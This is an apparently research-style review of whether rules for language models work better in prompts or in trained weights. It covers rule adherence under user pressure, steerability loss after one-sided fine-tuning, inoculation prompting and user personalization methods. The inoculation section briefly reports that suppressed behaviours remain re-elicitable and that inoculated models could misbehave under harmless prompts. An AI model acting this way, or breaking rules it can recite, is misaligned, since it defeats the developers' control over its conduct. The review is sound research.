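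Rules about form seem to be much harder for models to follow than rules about content. In *ComplexIF* (2026), frontier models satisfied only 37.5% of the individual requirements that a program could check, but 90.6% of requirements such as keeping a persona or staying within a scope. The studio's ban on injuries belongs to the second group, which is encouraging, but a failure rate of about 9% is still too high for a studio that wants fewer than 1% violations.

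Small failure rates also add up over a conversation. *EVA-Bench* (2026) found at least one policy violation in 61% of conversations with voice agents. A figure like that can arise even if compliance doesn't decline as a conversation goes on. If an agent had a 5% chance of breaking a rule in each answer, a conversation of 20 answers would have a 64% chance of at least one violation (1 − 0.95²⁰).

Pressure from the user can weaken adherence to prompted requirements more than the length of the conversation does. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) tested seven models by giving them research briefs with firm limits, such as a budget, and asking for a proposal. Over six turns, the user either wrote "Continue" or kept asking for something more novel or more elaborate. Adherence, scored from 0 to 4, was 3.77 after a single turn, 3.66 after six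 turns with "Continue" and 3.45 after six turns of pressure. Human raters found a clear violation in 7.7% of the single-turn proposals they checked and in 36.6% of those written under pressure.

When Kruthof asked the models to restate the brief, they did so almost perfectly, but they still didn't always follow it. The share of pressured conversations in which a model recited the limits correctly but didn't fully respect them ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. With a stricter judge, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%, so the gap between models is more reliable than the exact rates. Having the model review the brief midway helped some models but not others, so reminders may not be enough for a model that can already recite the limits.

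Milder pressure is less likely to make models break rules. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) found that when models were neutrally asked to double-check answers that followed the rules, their answers still followed them 80% to 100% of the time, except with GLM, a Chinese model.

The newest models differ from one another as much as the older ones did. Ding and colleagues extended their test in September 2026 and found a large shift in Claude Opus 5 (1.20 points), almost none in GPT-6, and an intermediate one in Claude Fable 5.1. Their judges disagreed about the size of such shifts and, in the main study, even about the direction of the average shift, so these numbers are best read as a rough ranking. A studio can't assume that a newer model will stay in character better, so it would have to test the model it plans to use in conversations as long as those its writers have.

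### A fair test for large models

The evidence for training comes from small models, and most of the evidence on large models doesn't compare a prompted rule with a trained version of the same rule. To settle this, a developer would have to repeat the experiment of Lowet and Kurzeja on a frontier model, or at least on one of the largest open ones, and test prompting in its strongest form. One version would have the rule only at the start, another would add a one-sentence reminder before each request, and a third would have the rule trained into an adapter. All three should start from a model that already ranks instructions by source, and the developer should tune them until they refuse the same number of permitted requests in short conversations.

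The test could then compare violations after 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens. It should use real conversations as well as filler, because Ding and colleagues found that the two affect models differently. It should also include both cooperative users and users who push against the rule. If the version with reminders did as well as the adapter in every condition, durability would be a poor reason to train. If the adapter did better only when users pushed against the rule, the studio might train the character that talks to players and keep using a prompt for the scriptwriters' assistant.

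## Whether training on one set of requirements makes later prompts less effective

If a fine-tuned model follows new prompts as well as it did before training, the studio risks little by fine-tuning. It could train the children's rules into the model today and add an exception to the prompt when the writers decide to allow scraped knees. But if training makes prompts less effective, each requirement trained into the model makes the next change harder, and the studio may have to retrain to undo earlier training. Some distilled models do worse when given their old prompt again, which is one warning sign of this problem.

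Training is supposed to change a model's default, which is what it writes when the prompt doesn't specify otherwise. Steerability is how faithfully the model adopts the behaviour or viewpoint specified in its prompt. An assistant could write mild fight scenes by default and still write a bloody one on request, so a changed default is not evidence that the model has become less steerable.

### How a small preference grows

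Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can turn a slight preference into a near certainty. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, write the weight on the penalty as 1/β, so a larger β means stronger training, the reverse of the notation in which β multiplies the penalty. The best possible model under this objective gives an answer *y* the probability

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y')}}$$

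In words, training multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(β × reward) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose that before training, the assistant is equally likely to write a scene that leaves the troll stuck in the mud or one that leaves it bleeding on the ground, and that the reward is 0.9 for the mud scene and 0.7 for the bleeding scene. With β = 5, training multiplies the odds of the mud scene by exp(5 × 0.2), or about 2.7, which raises its probability from 50% to 73%. With β = 25, the factor is about 148 and the probability is 99.3%. The reward for the mud scene is still only 0.2 higher, and that difference may come from a narrow majority among the people who rated the scenes.

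The same factor could outweigh a prompt. If the older game's rules make the bloody scene 99 times as likely as the mud scene, but training has multiplied the odds of the mud scene by 148 whatever the prompt, the mud scene will appear 60% of the time despite the rules. With β = 5, it would appear less than 3% of the time. But the formula applies only to prompts used in training, and a reward that took the older game's rules into account would favour the bloody scene when the prompt includes them. Only an experiment can show whether a preference learned without those rules carries over to prompts that contain them.

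### Training towards one side of a disagreement

Dierking and colleagues ran that experiment with CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each question has two reasonable answers, one at each end of one of the six cultural dimensions defined by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede. One question is whether someone who disagrees with a team leader should defend their own view or defer to the leader's experience. Another is whether to fix a trip's itinerary in advance or leave it open.

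The researchers trained one copy of a model towards each end of each dimension, which makes twelve runs. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and reinforcement learning on Llama. They held back every question about work or family and a third of the rest for testing.

They measured the default by asking the test questions without guidance. They measured steerability by adding a principle, such as putting personal choice first, and telling the model to follow it without exception. A question counted as steerable only if the model gave the requested answer for both ends of the dimension. They also tested recognition by asking which of the two answers fitted a principle, regardless of which the model preferred. Finally, they trained the finished Llama models on recognition questions alone, and the last column below shows the results.

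| Llama 3.1, supervised fine-tuning | Before | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions towards both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognizes the answers for both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Default in its own words (4 is neutral, 7 the trained side) | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Follows instructions in its own words (7 is full agreement) | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

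One-sided training almost eliminated steerability in the multiple-choice test. The results were nearly the same for work and family, topics the models had never trained on, so the models had learned a general preference for one side. Llama's steerability had already dropped to 27% after 48 of more than 1,300 training steps.

The DPO runs are more encouraging for a developer. Even the lightest training (β = 0.5) changed GPT-4.1 mini's default almost completely, but steerability stayed above 80%. With β = 20, steerability fell below 25%. A studio could therefore train lightly, test each saved version of the model with the older game's rules, and stop before those rules lose effect.

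In the reinforcement learning runs, Llama chose the trained side by default on 52% of questions at β = 5, 69% at β = 20 and 92% at β = 1,000. Dierking and colleagues also reversed some of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among raters. At β = 1,000, Llama still chose the trained side by default on 93% of questions when a quarter of the labels were reversed, and on 70% when 45% were. As one would expect from the exponential formula, the model trained with a quarter of the labels reversed learned to give the majority's answer nearly always rather than three quarters of the time.

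Most of these figures come from choices between A and B, and the losses were much smaller when Llama answered in its own words. When it was told to argue for the side that training had opposed, its score fell from 6.28 to 5.12, which is still on the requested side of neutral. At one point in training, the models picked the trained option on almost every question regardless of the instruction, but their prose still leaned the other way when the prompt asked for that. The studio's assistant writes scenes, so the prose results are probably more relevant to it.

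Stronger training didn't clearly harm instruction-following more in prose, either. After reinforcement learning, the models trained with β = 10 followed instructions less well (4.31) than those trained with β = 1,000 (5.38), and the length of training seemed to matter more than β.

Dierking and colleagues also scored multiple-choice answers by comparing the probabilities of the letters A and B, but some trained models gave little probability to either letter. This problem doesn't explain the loss of steerability after supervised fine-tuning, because the six models that still put at least 80% of their probability on the letters lost it too. The share fell below 40% in most of the reinforcement learning set-ups, so those scores are less reliable. Each set-up also had only one training run.

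### Why the instruction stops working

A model that fails to follow an instruction may still be able to identify the answer the instruction calls for, or it may have lost that ability. Dierking and colleagues compared the results of steering and recognition tests question by question and found that where steering failed, recognition had usually failed too. On a smaller set of questions, the model recognized the right answer but didn't give it.

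Recognition training then restored most of what the models had lost. In this training, the models were given a principle from either side and had to pick the answer that matched it, but they were never told to act on the principle. After a few steps, recognition and steerability were both above 90%, and the models still picked the trained side by default on an average of 90% of questions. For one model, which had been trained towards short-term thinking, that rate fell to 35%.

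The models may simply have learned to pick the trained answer whenever they saw two options. They seem unlikely to have forgotten the opposing view, since they could still argue for it in prose and recovered so fast. None of the one-sided training examples contained a principle, so the models could ignore principles without doing any worse. If this explanation is right, the damage came partly from leaving principles out of the training data, and training on varied requirements should help prevent it.

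Dierking and colleagues don't claim that lost recognition causes lost steerability. The two tests use similar wording, so practice on one may have helped with the other. Their replication used political survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans disagree. There, one-sided training lowered Llama's steerability from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%, so failed recognition can't be the whole explanation. Recognition training still raised steerability to 66%, while the default stayed at 90%.

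The studio could copy this remedy with little effort. After training the model on children's scenes, it would add some questions in which the model sees two scenes and a page of rules and picks the scene that fits. The questions would draw on both games' rules. Nobody has tested this with rules as detailed as the studio's.

Dierking and colleagues also propose letting the developer set how often each perspective should appear by default, and changing the training objective to penalize departures from that mix. In two trial runs, divergence from the chosen mix fell from 0.58 to 0.24 and from 1.12 to 0.67. They didn't test whether this preserves steerability. The developer of a children's game also doesn't need a fixed share of gory scenes.

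### One-sided training and ordinary training

Companies don't train their released models this way. Ordinary post-training combines many objectives and usually includes practice at following system prompts, and Dierking and colleagues say their experiment isn't meant to describe deployed models. Their results should therefore concern a studio less if it only writes prompts for a provider's model than if it fine-tunes such a model on nothing but gentle scenes, because that training is one-sided.

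*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of ordinary post-training by comparing the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B. On tasks that require a model to adapt to something new, such as predicting a person's next survey answer from some of their earlier ones, the tuned model was significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in only 7. On ordinary tests of knowledge and ability, also with examples in the prompt, tuning lowered accuracy in only 2 of 24 comparisons and raised it in 8.

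The drops in accuracy could be small. On answers to the World Values Survey, tuning lowered Gemma's accuracy from 42.1% to 40.4%, Qwen's from 41.1% to 40.6% and Llama's from 41.6% to 39.4%. The models' confidence changed far more. Gemma's average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's real answer, rose from 1.50 to 4.10, so the probability of a typical real answer fell from about 22% to under 2%. The tuned model had concentrated its probability on the answers it ranked highest, much as the exponential formula does.

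These tests steer a model with descriptions and examples rather than direct instructions, which instruction tuning makes models much better at following. The results therefore apply less to a prompt that lists rules than to one that gives examples, such as a scriptwriter's prompt containing three old scenes and asking for a fourth like them. Sorensen and colleagues suspect that tuning creates tendencies too strong for examples to override, or that it relies too heavily on tasks with one right answer, but they leave the cause to later work. Their own method trains a pretrained model on a wide variety of tasks set by descriptions and examples. On new multiple-choice tasks, it matched or beat the pretrained model's accuracy in 13 of 15 comparisons.

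A developer can also strengthen a prompt without retraining. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* describes a setting, α, that amplifies the system prompt's effect as the model generates text. The setting can only multiply an effect the prompt already has, so the developer still needs a clear prompt. The method changes how the model selects words, so the studio would probably need an open model to use it.

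### Limiting what the weights absorb

Developers can also try to keep a trained behaviour narrow from the start. In inoculation prompting, they put a request for an unwanted behaviour in the training prompts and remove it afterwards. Two papers, both called *Inoculation Prompting*, introduced the method in October 2025, one by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues and the other by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues.

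The studio might use inoculation to teach the assistant its house style from the older game's scripts, nearly all of which are bloody. Ordinary fine-tuning would teach the assistant both the style and the bloodiness. With inoculation, every training example would include a system prompt such as "You always write bloody fights". Once the studio removed that prompt, the assistant should keep the style but write far less bloody scripts.

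Tan and colleagues showed the effect by training GPT-4.1 to answer mathematics questions in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the training prompts omitted that line, the model learned to use both Spanish and capitals.

One suggested explanation is that a prompt requesting the unwanted behaviour during training makes that behaviour less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model as a whole. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce the negative natural logarithm of each answer's probability. If the assistant would write a given bloody scene with a probability of 10% unprompted and 90% when asked for blood, the prompt alone cuts that quantity from 2.30 to 0.11, leaving little for fine-tuning to reduce by changing the weights.

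If this is right, the prompt has to describe the unwanted behaviour. In these experiments, a placebo prompt with similar wording but no mention of that behaviour didn't work. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts which drew out more of the behaviour before training generally protected better against it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. But a small change in wording can make a prompt much less effective, as happened when "Behave as if the above solution is correct" was changed to "Respond as if". In one of two tests on data without the unwanted behaviour, inoculation made the model worse at following instructions.

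The explanation also fits how OpenAI's models came to mention goblins even without the Nerdy prompt. Asking for a nerdy manner presumably doesn't make a model much more likely to mention goblins, so training still had to change the weights substantially to produce the habit. However, OpenAI was using reinforcement learning, and both inoculation papers tested only supervised fine-tuning.

Inoculation is nearly the reverse of context distillation, which leaves the prompt out of training so that the model learns to behave as if the prompt were there. The studio could therefore leave out of its training prompts only the rules it never expects to change. It should state any rule it may change next month in those prompts, so that the behaviour stays tied to an instruction it can edit.

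That tie is loose, since Tan and colleagues could still bring out the inoculated behaviour fairly easily with a prompt. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) likewise concludes that the method makes a behaviour rarer by default but still accessible. This suits a studio that still needs gore for its older game, but it is dangerous when the behaviour is harmful, particularly because *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that inoculated GPT-4.1 models could misbehave even under harmless system prompts.

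The behaviour that a developer wants to keep can also become tied to the training prompt. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that when every training example contained an irrelevant sentence, removing that sentence sometimes suppressed what the model had learned. Part of inoculation's apparent success may therefore come from training with one fixed prompt and testing with another, whatever the training prompt says. Rephrasing the inoculation prompt in thousands of ways brought back much of the wanted behaviour, but in most of their experiments it brought back the unwanted behaviour too.

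Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, get a better result by using a small number of clean examples, which show the wanted behaviour without the unwanted one. In the studio's archive, these would be the few scenes in the house style that contain no blood. The method pairs the clean examples with varied ordinary prompts, repeats them until they make up a quarter of the training data, and inoculates everything else. In six experiments where clean examples made up 5% of the original data, the method reduced the unwanted behaviour in every case and, on average, kept more of the wanted behaviour than plain inoculation.

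Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested whether a known behaviour stayed away or came back, but they did not test whether the model would obey a new rule about scraped knees. Their results do suggest that the studio should treat any doubtful scene as bloody when it sorts its archive, because putting bloody scenes among the clean ones by mistake would let much more blood into the model's output, while inoculating a few bloodless scenes would do little harm.

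## Adapting to individual users

The studio has only two games but twenty scriptwriters, each with their own idea of a good scene. A consumer product may have to suit millions of users.

A scriptwriter's personal taste is harder to work with than a rule about injuries. The studio can generate thousands of scenes to illustrate its rule, but a new scriptwriter may have provided only a few scenes and corrections to learn from. Some people can't describe their preferences, and one writer's preferences may vary by character, such as dry lines for the villain but puns for the comic sidekick.

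The simplest way to adapt a model to a user is to put a short written profile in the prompt. Retrieval software can also search the user's past work for pieces that resemble the current request and add them to the prompt. A developer can also train an adapter for each user, or train one shared model to infer any user's taste from a few examples. More recently, researchers have built networks that produce a user's adapter directly from a profile.

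| Method | Stored for each user | When the user's taste changes |
|---|---|---|
| Written profile | A few kilobytes of text | Edit the text |
| Retrieval | The user's past work | Add newer work |
| Adapter trained per user | Often tens of megabytes | Train again |
| Shared model that infers tastes | A few labelled choices | Replace the choices |
| Adapter generated from a profile | An adapter, or just the profile | Run the network again |

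### Searching a user's history or training on it

*Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Salemi and Zamani, 2024) tests retrieval and per-user adapters on LaMP, a benchmark of seven tasks such as predicting how someone will rate a product or writing the subject line they would give an email. The model was FlanT5-XXL, an older model with 11 billion weights. Retrieval improved on the unpersonalized model by 14.92% on average, and adapters by only 1.07%. Using both gave a 15.98% improvement, about one point more than retrieval alone.

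For email subject lines, ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with what the user wrote, was 0.335 without personalization, 0.343 with the best adapter, 0.433 with the best retrieval method and 0.437 with both. Lack of data probably explains much of the adapters' weakness. Users had an average of 16 to 205 past items, depending on the task, and adapters helped more when users had more items.

Retrieval also has to find the right items. On a tweet-paraphrasing task, plain keyword search scored slightly worse than no personalization (0.446 against 0.449), while a system that picked a search method for each request scored 0.461.

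Each adapter took up 55 megabytes, so a million users' adapters would take up 55 terabytes. A large company could store that, but training the adapters is a bigger obstacle. The experiments took more than 10,000 GPU hours, and in the break-even calculation, the savings on one person's requests would have to make up for training that person's adapter.

Later results are more favorable to adapters. *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (Tan, Zeng and colleagues) proposed giving every user their own adapter. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested that approach against several others with Qwen2.5 7B. The table shows averages over three classification tasks and six writing tasks.

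| Method | Classification accuracy | Writing (ROUGE-1) | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 0.505 | 0.287 | 32 ms |
| Two retrieved items in the prompt | 0.507 | 0.301 | 45 ms |
| Profile in the prompt | 0.565 | 0.312 | 67 ms |
| Full history in the prompt | 0.575 | 0.310 | 462 ms |
| Adapter trained for the user | 0.568 | 0.301 | 36 ms |
| Adapter generated from a profile | 0.580 | 0.322 | 40 ms |

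Trained adapters now clearly beat simple retrieval at classification, but a profile in the prompt worked about as well as the adapters. The prompt's contents mattered more than whether the personal information was in the prompt or the weights. The adapters' main advantage was speed, since the model didn't have to read a long history before every answer.

### Learning to infer a taste from a few choices

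Janus learned to follow preferences stated in its system prompt, but a scriptwriter who can't describe their taste may still be able to say which of two lines is better. In *Personalized Adaptation via In-Context Preference Learning* (2024), Lau, Choi and colleagues trained a single small network to adapt to such choices, and it outperformed a method that blended separately trained models. But they tested it only in a simulation with three groups of users and four possible answers, without a language model.

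Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, applied the same idea to Llama 3.2 3B. FSPO stands for few-shot preference optimization. Each training example begins with several choices by one user, $C_u$, and then gives a new request *x* with an answer $y_w$ that this user prefers and an answer $y_l$ that they don't. Training minimizes the average loss over many users:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{u}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)} \big[\, \ell_\theta(x, y_w, y_l \mid C_u) \,\big]$$

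The loss ℓ can be that of DPO or the closely related IPO, which trains the model toward a fixed margin between the better and worse answers. As in Janus's training, the right answer depends on the user, so the model can't ignore the user's earlier choices. After training, a new user only has to make a few choices, which are added to the prompt, and the weights stay the same for everyone.

Eight choices between two options can distinguish at most 2⁸ = 256 tastes, so the model also has to rely on what it has learned about which preferences tend to go together. In an extended version, the model first writes a description of the user from their choices, then uses it to answer. Singh and colleagues trained the model to write these descriptions by rewarding those that were closer to the true one. A scriptwriter could read the description and correct it.

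### Why the invented users had to be both varied and consistent

Singh and colleagues generated more than a million synthetic preferences because collecting enough choices from real people would have been slow and expensive. They borrowed an idea from robotics, where a robot trained in many varied simulations is more likely to cope with the real world. Each invented user serves as one simulation, and a real person will ideally fall within the range the invented users cover.

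Adapting to individual users requires answers that really differ from one another. Asking one model for ten answers to the same question produced near-copies, with an average similarity of 0.94 on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Singh and colleagues therefore had the model list different viewpoints first and write an answer from each. For a question about learning to cook, one answer might recommend online videos and another a cooking class. Listing viewpoints first lowered the average similarity to 0.78, and using several models lowered it to 0.71.

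The invented users had to be consistent as well as varied, so that a user's earlier choices would help predict the next one. If a user's description doesn't mention diet, the labelling model may choose vegan cakes for them in one example and a steakhouse in another. A model trained on such data would learn to ignore past choices. To prevent this, whenever a description didn't settle a choice, GPT-4o picked an answer at random and added a detail to the description so that later choices would agree with it.

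The effect was measured by having GPT-4o label the same pairs repeatedly. The entropy of its verdicts, which is 0 if they always agree and 0.69 if they are split evenly, fell from 0.64 to 0.13, roughly the change from a 66–34 split to a 97–3 split. Pairs were discarded if the verdict changed when the answers swapped places, and data was regenerated if users disagreed too much, since the model can apply what it learned from one user to another only if their tastes partly overlap.

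### How well FSPO worked

The largest test used 1,500 synthetic users, who differed in age, gender and region and asked everyday questions. A judge given each user's description compared the personalized answers with those of the unpersonalized Llama model.

| Method | Win rate over the unpersonalized model |
|---|---|
| User's choices in the prompt, no training | 63.2% |
| Ordinary IPO | 72.4% |
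| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO with an inferred description | 90.3% |
| True description in the prompt, no training | 90.9% |

Ordinary preference training already won 72.4% of comparisons, so a large part of FSPO's advantage over the original model was probably general quality rather than personalization. In the last row, the untrained model did slightly better than FSPO once it had the user's true description. The training mainly helped the model find out what the user wanted. If a scriptwriter can explain their taste well, the studio may only need to put the explanation in the prompt.

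FSPO also did well in two narrower tests. In the first, 550 synthetic users with different educational backgrounds wanted explanations at their own level. FSPO won 91.8% of comparisons, while putting the choices in the prompt won 81.4%. In the second, users wanted film and book reviews that were positive or negative and short or long. The version with inferred descriptions won 92.3% for types of user it had trained on and 84.6% for new combinations. The abstract gives an overall win rate of 87% with synthetic users.

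The judge in these tests used much the same procedure that had labelled the training data, so a test with real people is more informative. Singh and colleagues recruited 50 people, who first chose between pairs of answers and then compared new answers on 11 questions. FSPO won 68.2% of comparisons with the original model and 72.3% with a model fine-tuned on varied answers from the same dataset. Results this far above 50% are unlikely to be due to chance, although the significance test seems to have treated several answers from one person as independent.

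The human study left out the two most useful comparisons: ordinary preference training, and an untrained model with the user's choices in its prompt. Its results therefore support the claim that training on invented users helps real ones, but they don't allow a precise estimate of how much of the benefit came from personalization.

### When the same person wants different things

FSPO gives each user one description, which would not be enough for the scriptwriter who likes puns only from the sidekick. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 756 synthetic histories that tests such cases. In one, a researcher wants to emphasize classical methods when writing with one colleague and computational methods with another. Each history has eight conversations in which the user gradually reveals their preferences by criticizing answers. The model must then infer which preference applies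 to a new request.

Kim and colleagues tested how well ten models could infer a user's preferences from past conversations, and none did it well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best, but only 49.1% of the preferences it inferred were correct, and it found 64.6% of the user's actual preferences. When it was given only the relevant conversations, those figures rose to 69.6% and 84.5%. It followed preferences well when told them outright, scoring 9.63 out of 10 for satisfying the user, compared with 7.16 when it had to work from the full history.

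DeepSeek-R1, another strong model, applied a preference from the wrong context in 86% of the 50 poor answers that the researchers inspected. Models also relied heavily on the latest conversations, which helped when a user had changed their mind but not when an older conversation was the relevant one. When each conversation was summarized first, the score of the smallest model, Mistral 7B, rose by 13 points, but the strongest models improved little.

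All ten models date from early 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better. The results still suggest that the studio should store each preference with its context ("no puns for the villain") and retrieve only those that fit the scene. With an adapter for each writer, the model would have to learn both the writer's preferences and when to apply each one from the same few examples.

### Making more data from a short history

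If a user has left too little data for training, a model can generate more. Zhang, Adila and colleagues (2025), in *Personalize Your LLM*, developed a method called Chameleon that can start from a single item in a user's history. A model writes one description of the user's taste and one of a neutral style, then answers requests in both ways. The pairs of answers serve as synthetic preference data, but Chameleon doesn't use them to train the weights. It uses them to find two directions in the numbers that the model computes while processing text: $\theta_P$ for the personal style and $\theta_N$ for the neutral one. As the model answers, it changes those numbers, *x*, in two steps:

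$$\hat{x} = x + \frac{\langle x, \theta_P\rangle}{\langle \theta_P, \theta_P\rangle}\,\theta_P, \qquad x_{\text{new}} = \hat{x} - \frac{\langle \hat{x}, \theta_N\rangle}{\langle \theta_N, \theta_N\rangle}\,\theta_N$$

The left-hand step doubles the component of *x* along the personal direction, and the right-hand step removes the component along the neutral direction. For example, if the personal direction is horizontal and the neutral direction is vertical, (2, 3) becomes (4, 0).

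Chameleon doubled Mistral 7B's accuracy at predicting which tag a user would give a film, from 0.198 to 0.396, even though the unedited model had the same user history in its prompt. The gain on tweets was small (0.354 to 0.381).

However, much of this improvement may not come from personalization. The method worked better when Zhang and colleagues pooled data from 100 users than when they used one user's data, and it still reached 0.363 on film tags for new users with no history. The edits may mostly have taught the model how people in general tag films. Very short histories limited the gain, and long ones reduced it, possibly by including outdated or irrelevant items. For a scriptwriter with three old scenes, Chameleon might be an easy way to get started, but the studio would need a model whose internal numbers it can change.

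### Producing an adapter without training it

Training an adapter takes many small updates to its weights. A hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network, can replace all of them with a single calculation. In Profile-to-PEFT, the system that Tan and colleagues built, a model summarizes the user's history and adds a few relevant items from it. Another model converts this text into a list of numbers, $e_u$, and the hypernetwork *f* turns the list into the two thin matrices of a LoRA:

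$$(A_u, B_u) = f(e_u), \qquad W_u = W + B_u A_u$$

The developer trains *f* once on many users by attaching each user's generated adapter to the model and measuring how well the model predicts that user's later behaviour. Generating an adapter for a new user was 33 times faster than training one. If a scriptwriter changes "hates puns" to "likes puns", the system can generate a new adapter almost as quickly as a developer could edit a prompt.

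Generated adapters had the best averages in the comparison with Qwen2.5 7B, but they did worse than individually trained adapters on five of the ten tasks. Their accuracy at sorting news articles was 0.716, compared with 0.781 for individually trained adapters, and their predictions of product ratings were off by an average of 0.38 points, compared with 0.28. Their lead on the writing tasks came largely from paraphrasing tweets. On the other five writing tasks, generated adapters and profiles in the prompt both averaged 0.299.

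Unusual users are a particular concern because the hypernetwork can only generalize from people it has seen. Tan and colleagues tested users chosen to be unlike those in training and found that generated adapters still beat individually trained ones overall. But a profile in the prompt beat the generated adapters at identifying citations (0.600 against 0.576), and the full history beat them at sorting news (0.655 against 0.624). Training on more varied users improved the results, while simply adding more users made little difference.

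*LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (Augenstein, Ding and colleagues at Google, 2026) presents a version built for phones, which generally lack the memory to train an adapter. The phone's own language model reads eight examples of the user's writing, and a small added network turns the result into an adapter without the examples leaving the phone. The results below are for Amazon reviews and a model with a billion weights, with ROUGE-1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

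| Method | ROUGE-1 | Users who gained |
|---|---|---|
| One adapter shared by all users | 33.06 | – |
| Shared adapter, with the user's examples in the prompt | 32.57 | 37% |
| Adapter trained for the user | 33.27 | 60% |
| Generated adapter | 34.08 | 77% |
| Adapter generated from another user's examples | 31.93 | 26% |

The last row shows that the adapters did depend on the user. Still, the gain over the shared adapter was only about one point, and the individually trained adapters were a weak baseline because they had just two training steps on eight examples. Augenstein and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to the text that the user had written. By that measure, examples in the prompt helped 98% of users, while generated adapters helped only 40%. Training the hypernetwork differently raised the 40% to 98% with almost the same ROUGE score, so the weakness may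 be fixable.

Augenstein and colleagues expect their method to work poorly for people with very unusual tastes, and think only individual training would help those people much. The developer also has to train the hypernetwork in advance, which takes several hours on 32 to 128 chips. A hypernetwork makes adapters for one model, so the developer would probably have to retrain it when that model is replaced.

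### Keeping personal taste within the rules

If a scriptwriter moves to the children's game after years on the older one, any method that learns from their history of bloody scenes may infer that they like such scenes, which is true but no longer relevant. Zhang and colleagues warn of a similar problem with Chameleon, which could produce harmful answers if a user's history contains harmful material. The personalization tests here measure how well a model matches a user, not whether it still follows a rule that conflicts with the user's taste. Singh and colleagues deliberately used only harmless questions.

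If the writer's taste is described in the prompt, the studio can state that its own rules come first, and a model that ranks instructions by source has at least been trained to respect that order. The studio can't rank a personal adapter below its rules in this way, because the adapter changes the weights that the model uses to interpret every instruction. The studio could test each adapter on the children's rules before using it if there were only twenty writers, but with a million players it would have to test a sample and run a filter on every scene.

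## Whether optimizing prompts and weights together beats either alone

A studio that has both an optimized prompt and a fine-tuned model can simply use them together, and Singla and colleagues expected a further gain from doing so. For that gain to count, the combination has to score higher than the better of the two methods would have scored alone with the same budget *B*:

$$J_{\text{both}}(B) > \max\{\,J_{\text{prompt}}(B),\; J_{\text{weights}}(B)\,\}$$

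Suppose the assistant keeps to the children's rules in 90% of scenes with an optimized prompt, 94% after fine-tuning and 95% with both. The combination is five points better than the prompt alone but only one point better than fine-tuning alone, and the studio might have gained that point by spending the prompt-search money on more training scenes. If the studio's rules change, the combination also needs to return to that level quickly, or the studio loses the main advantage of prompting.

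### Taking turns between prompts and weights

In *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization*, Soylu, Potts and Khattab (2024) alternated prompt optimization and fine-tuning on three tasks: questions that need several Wikipedia searches (HotPotQA), school mathematics (GSM8K), and naming iris species from measurements (Iris). To optimize a prompt, they collected the model's own correct worked answers and searched for the few that helped most as examples. To train the weights, they replaced the optimized prompt with a plain one and fine-tuned a LoRA adapter on the model's correct answers. The table shows the best percentage accuracy for each approach, including runs that applied the same method twice.

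| Task and model | Prompt only | Weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, Mistral 7B | 33.8 | 24.0 | 37.6 |
| HotPotQA, Llama 2 7B | 33.3 | 13.0 | 34.8 |
| HotPotQA, Llama 3 8B | 46.9 | 34.8 | 46.7 |
| GSM8K, Mistral 7B | 47.7 | 42.8 | 48.3 |
| GSM8K, Llama 2 7B | 26.0 | 24.1 | 27.3 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 77.9 | 75.1 | 78.9 |
| Iris, Mistral 7B | 59.3 | 38.0 | 66.7 |
| Iris, Llama 2 7B | 64.0 | – | 65.3 |
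| Iris, Llama 3 8B | 82.0 | 39.3 | 79.3 |

Optimizing both beat either alone in seven of nine cases, six of them by less than four points. But the last column reports the best of three orders (prompt first, weights first, or prompt, weights and prompt again), and no order was consistently best. A developer who chose the three-step order in advance would have beaten the better single method in only four of the nine cases. The Iris test set also has only 50 flowers, so the 1.3-point lead with Llama 2 is smaller than the gain from classifying one more flower correctly.

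### Why a better prompt for a trained model proves little

Optimized prompts clearly help fine-tuned models. DRPO raised the scores of tuned models, and optimizing the prompt after training improved accuracy in all eight cases that Soylu and colleagues could test. With Llama 3 on HotPotQA, accuracy rose from 34.8% to 43.6%. But Llama 3 reached 46.9% with an optimized prompt and without fine-tuning, so skipping the training would have been better in that case.

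Write θ′ for the trained weights and $p_0$ for the old prompt. Then

$$J(\theta', p_0) \;\le\; \max_p J(\theta', p) \;\le\; \max_{\theta,\,p} J(\theta, p)$$

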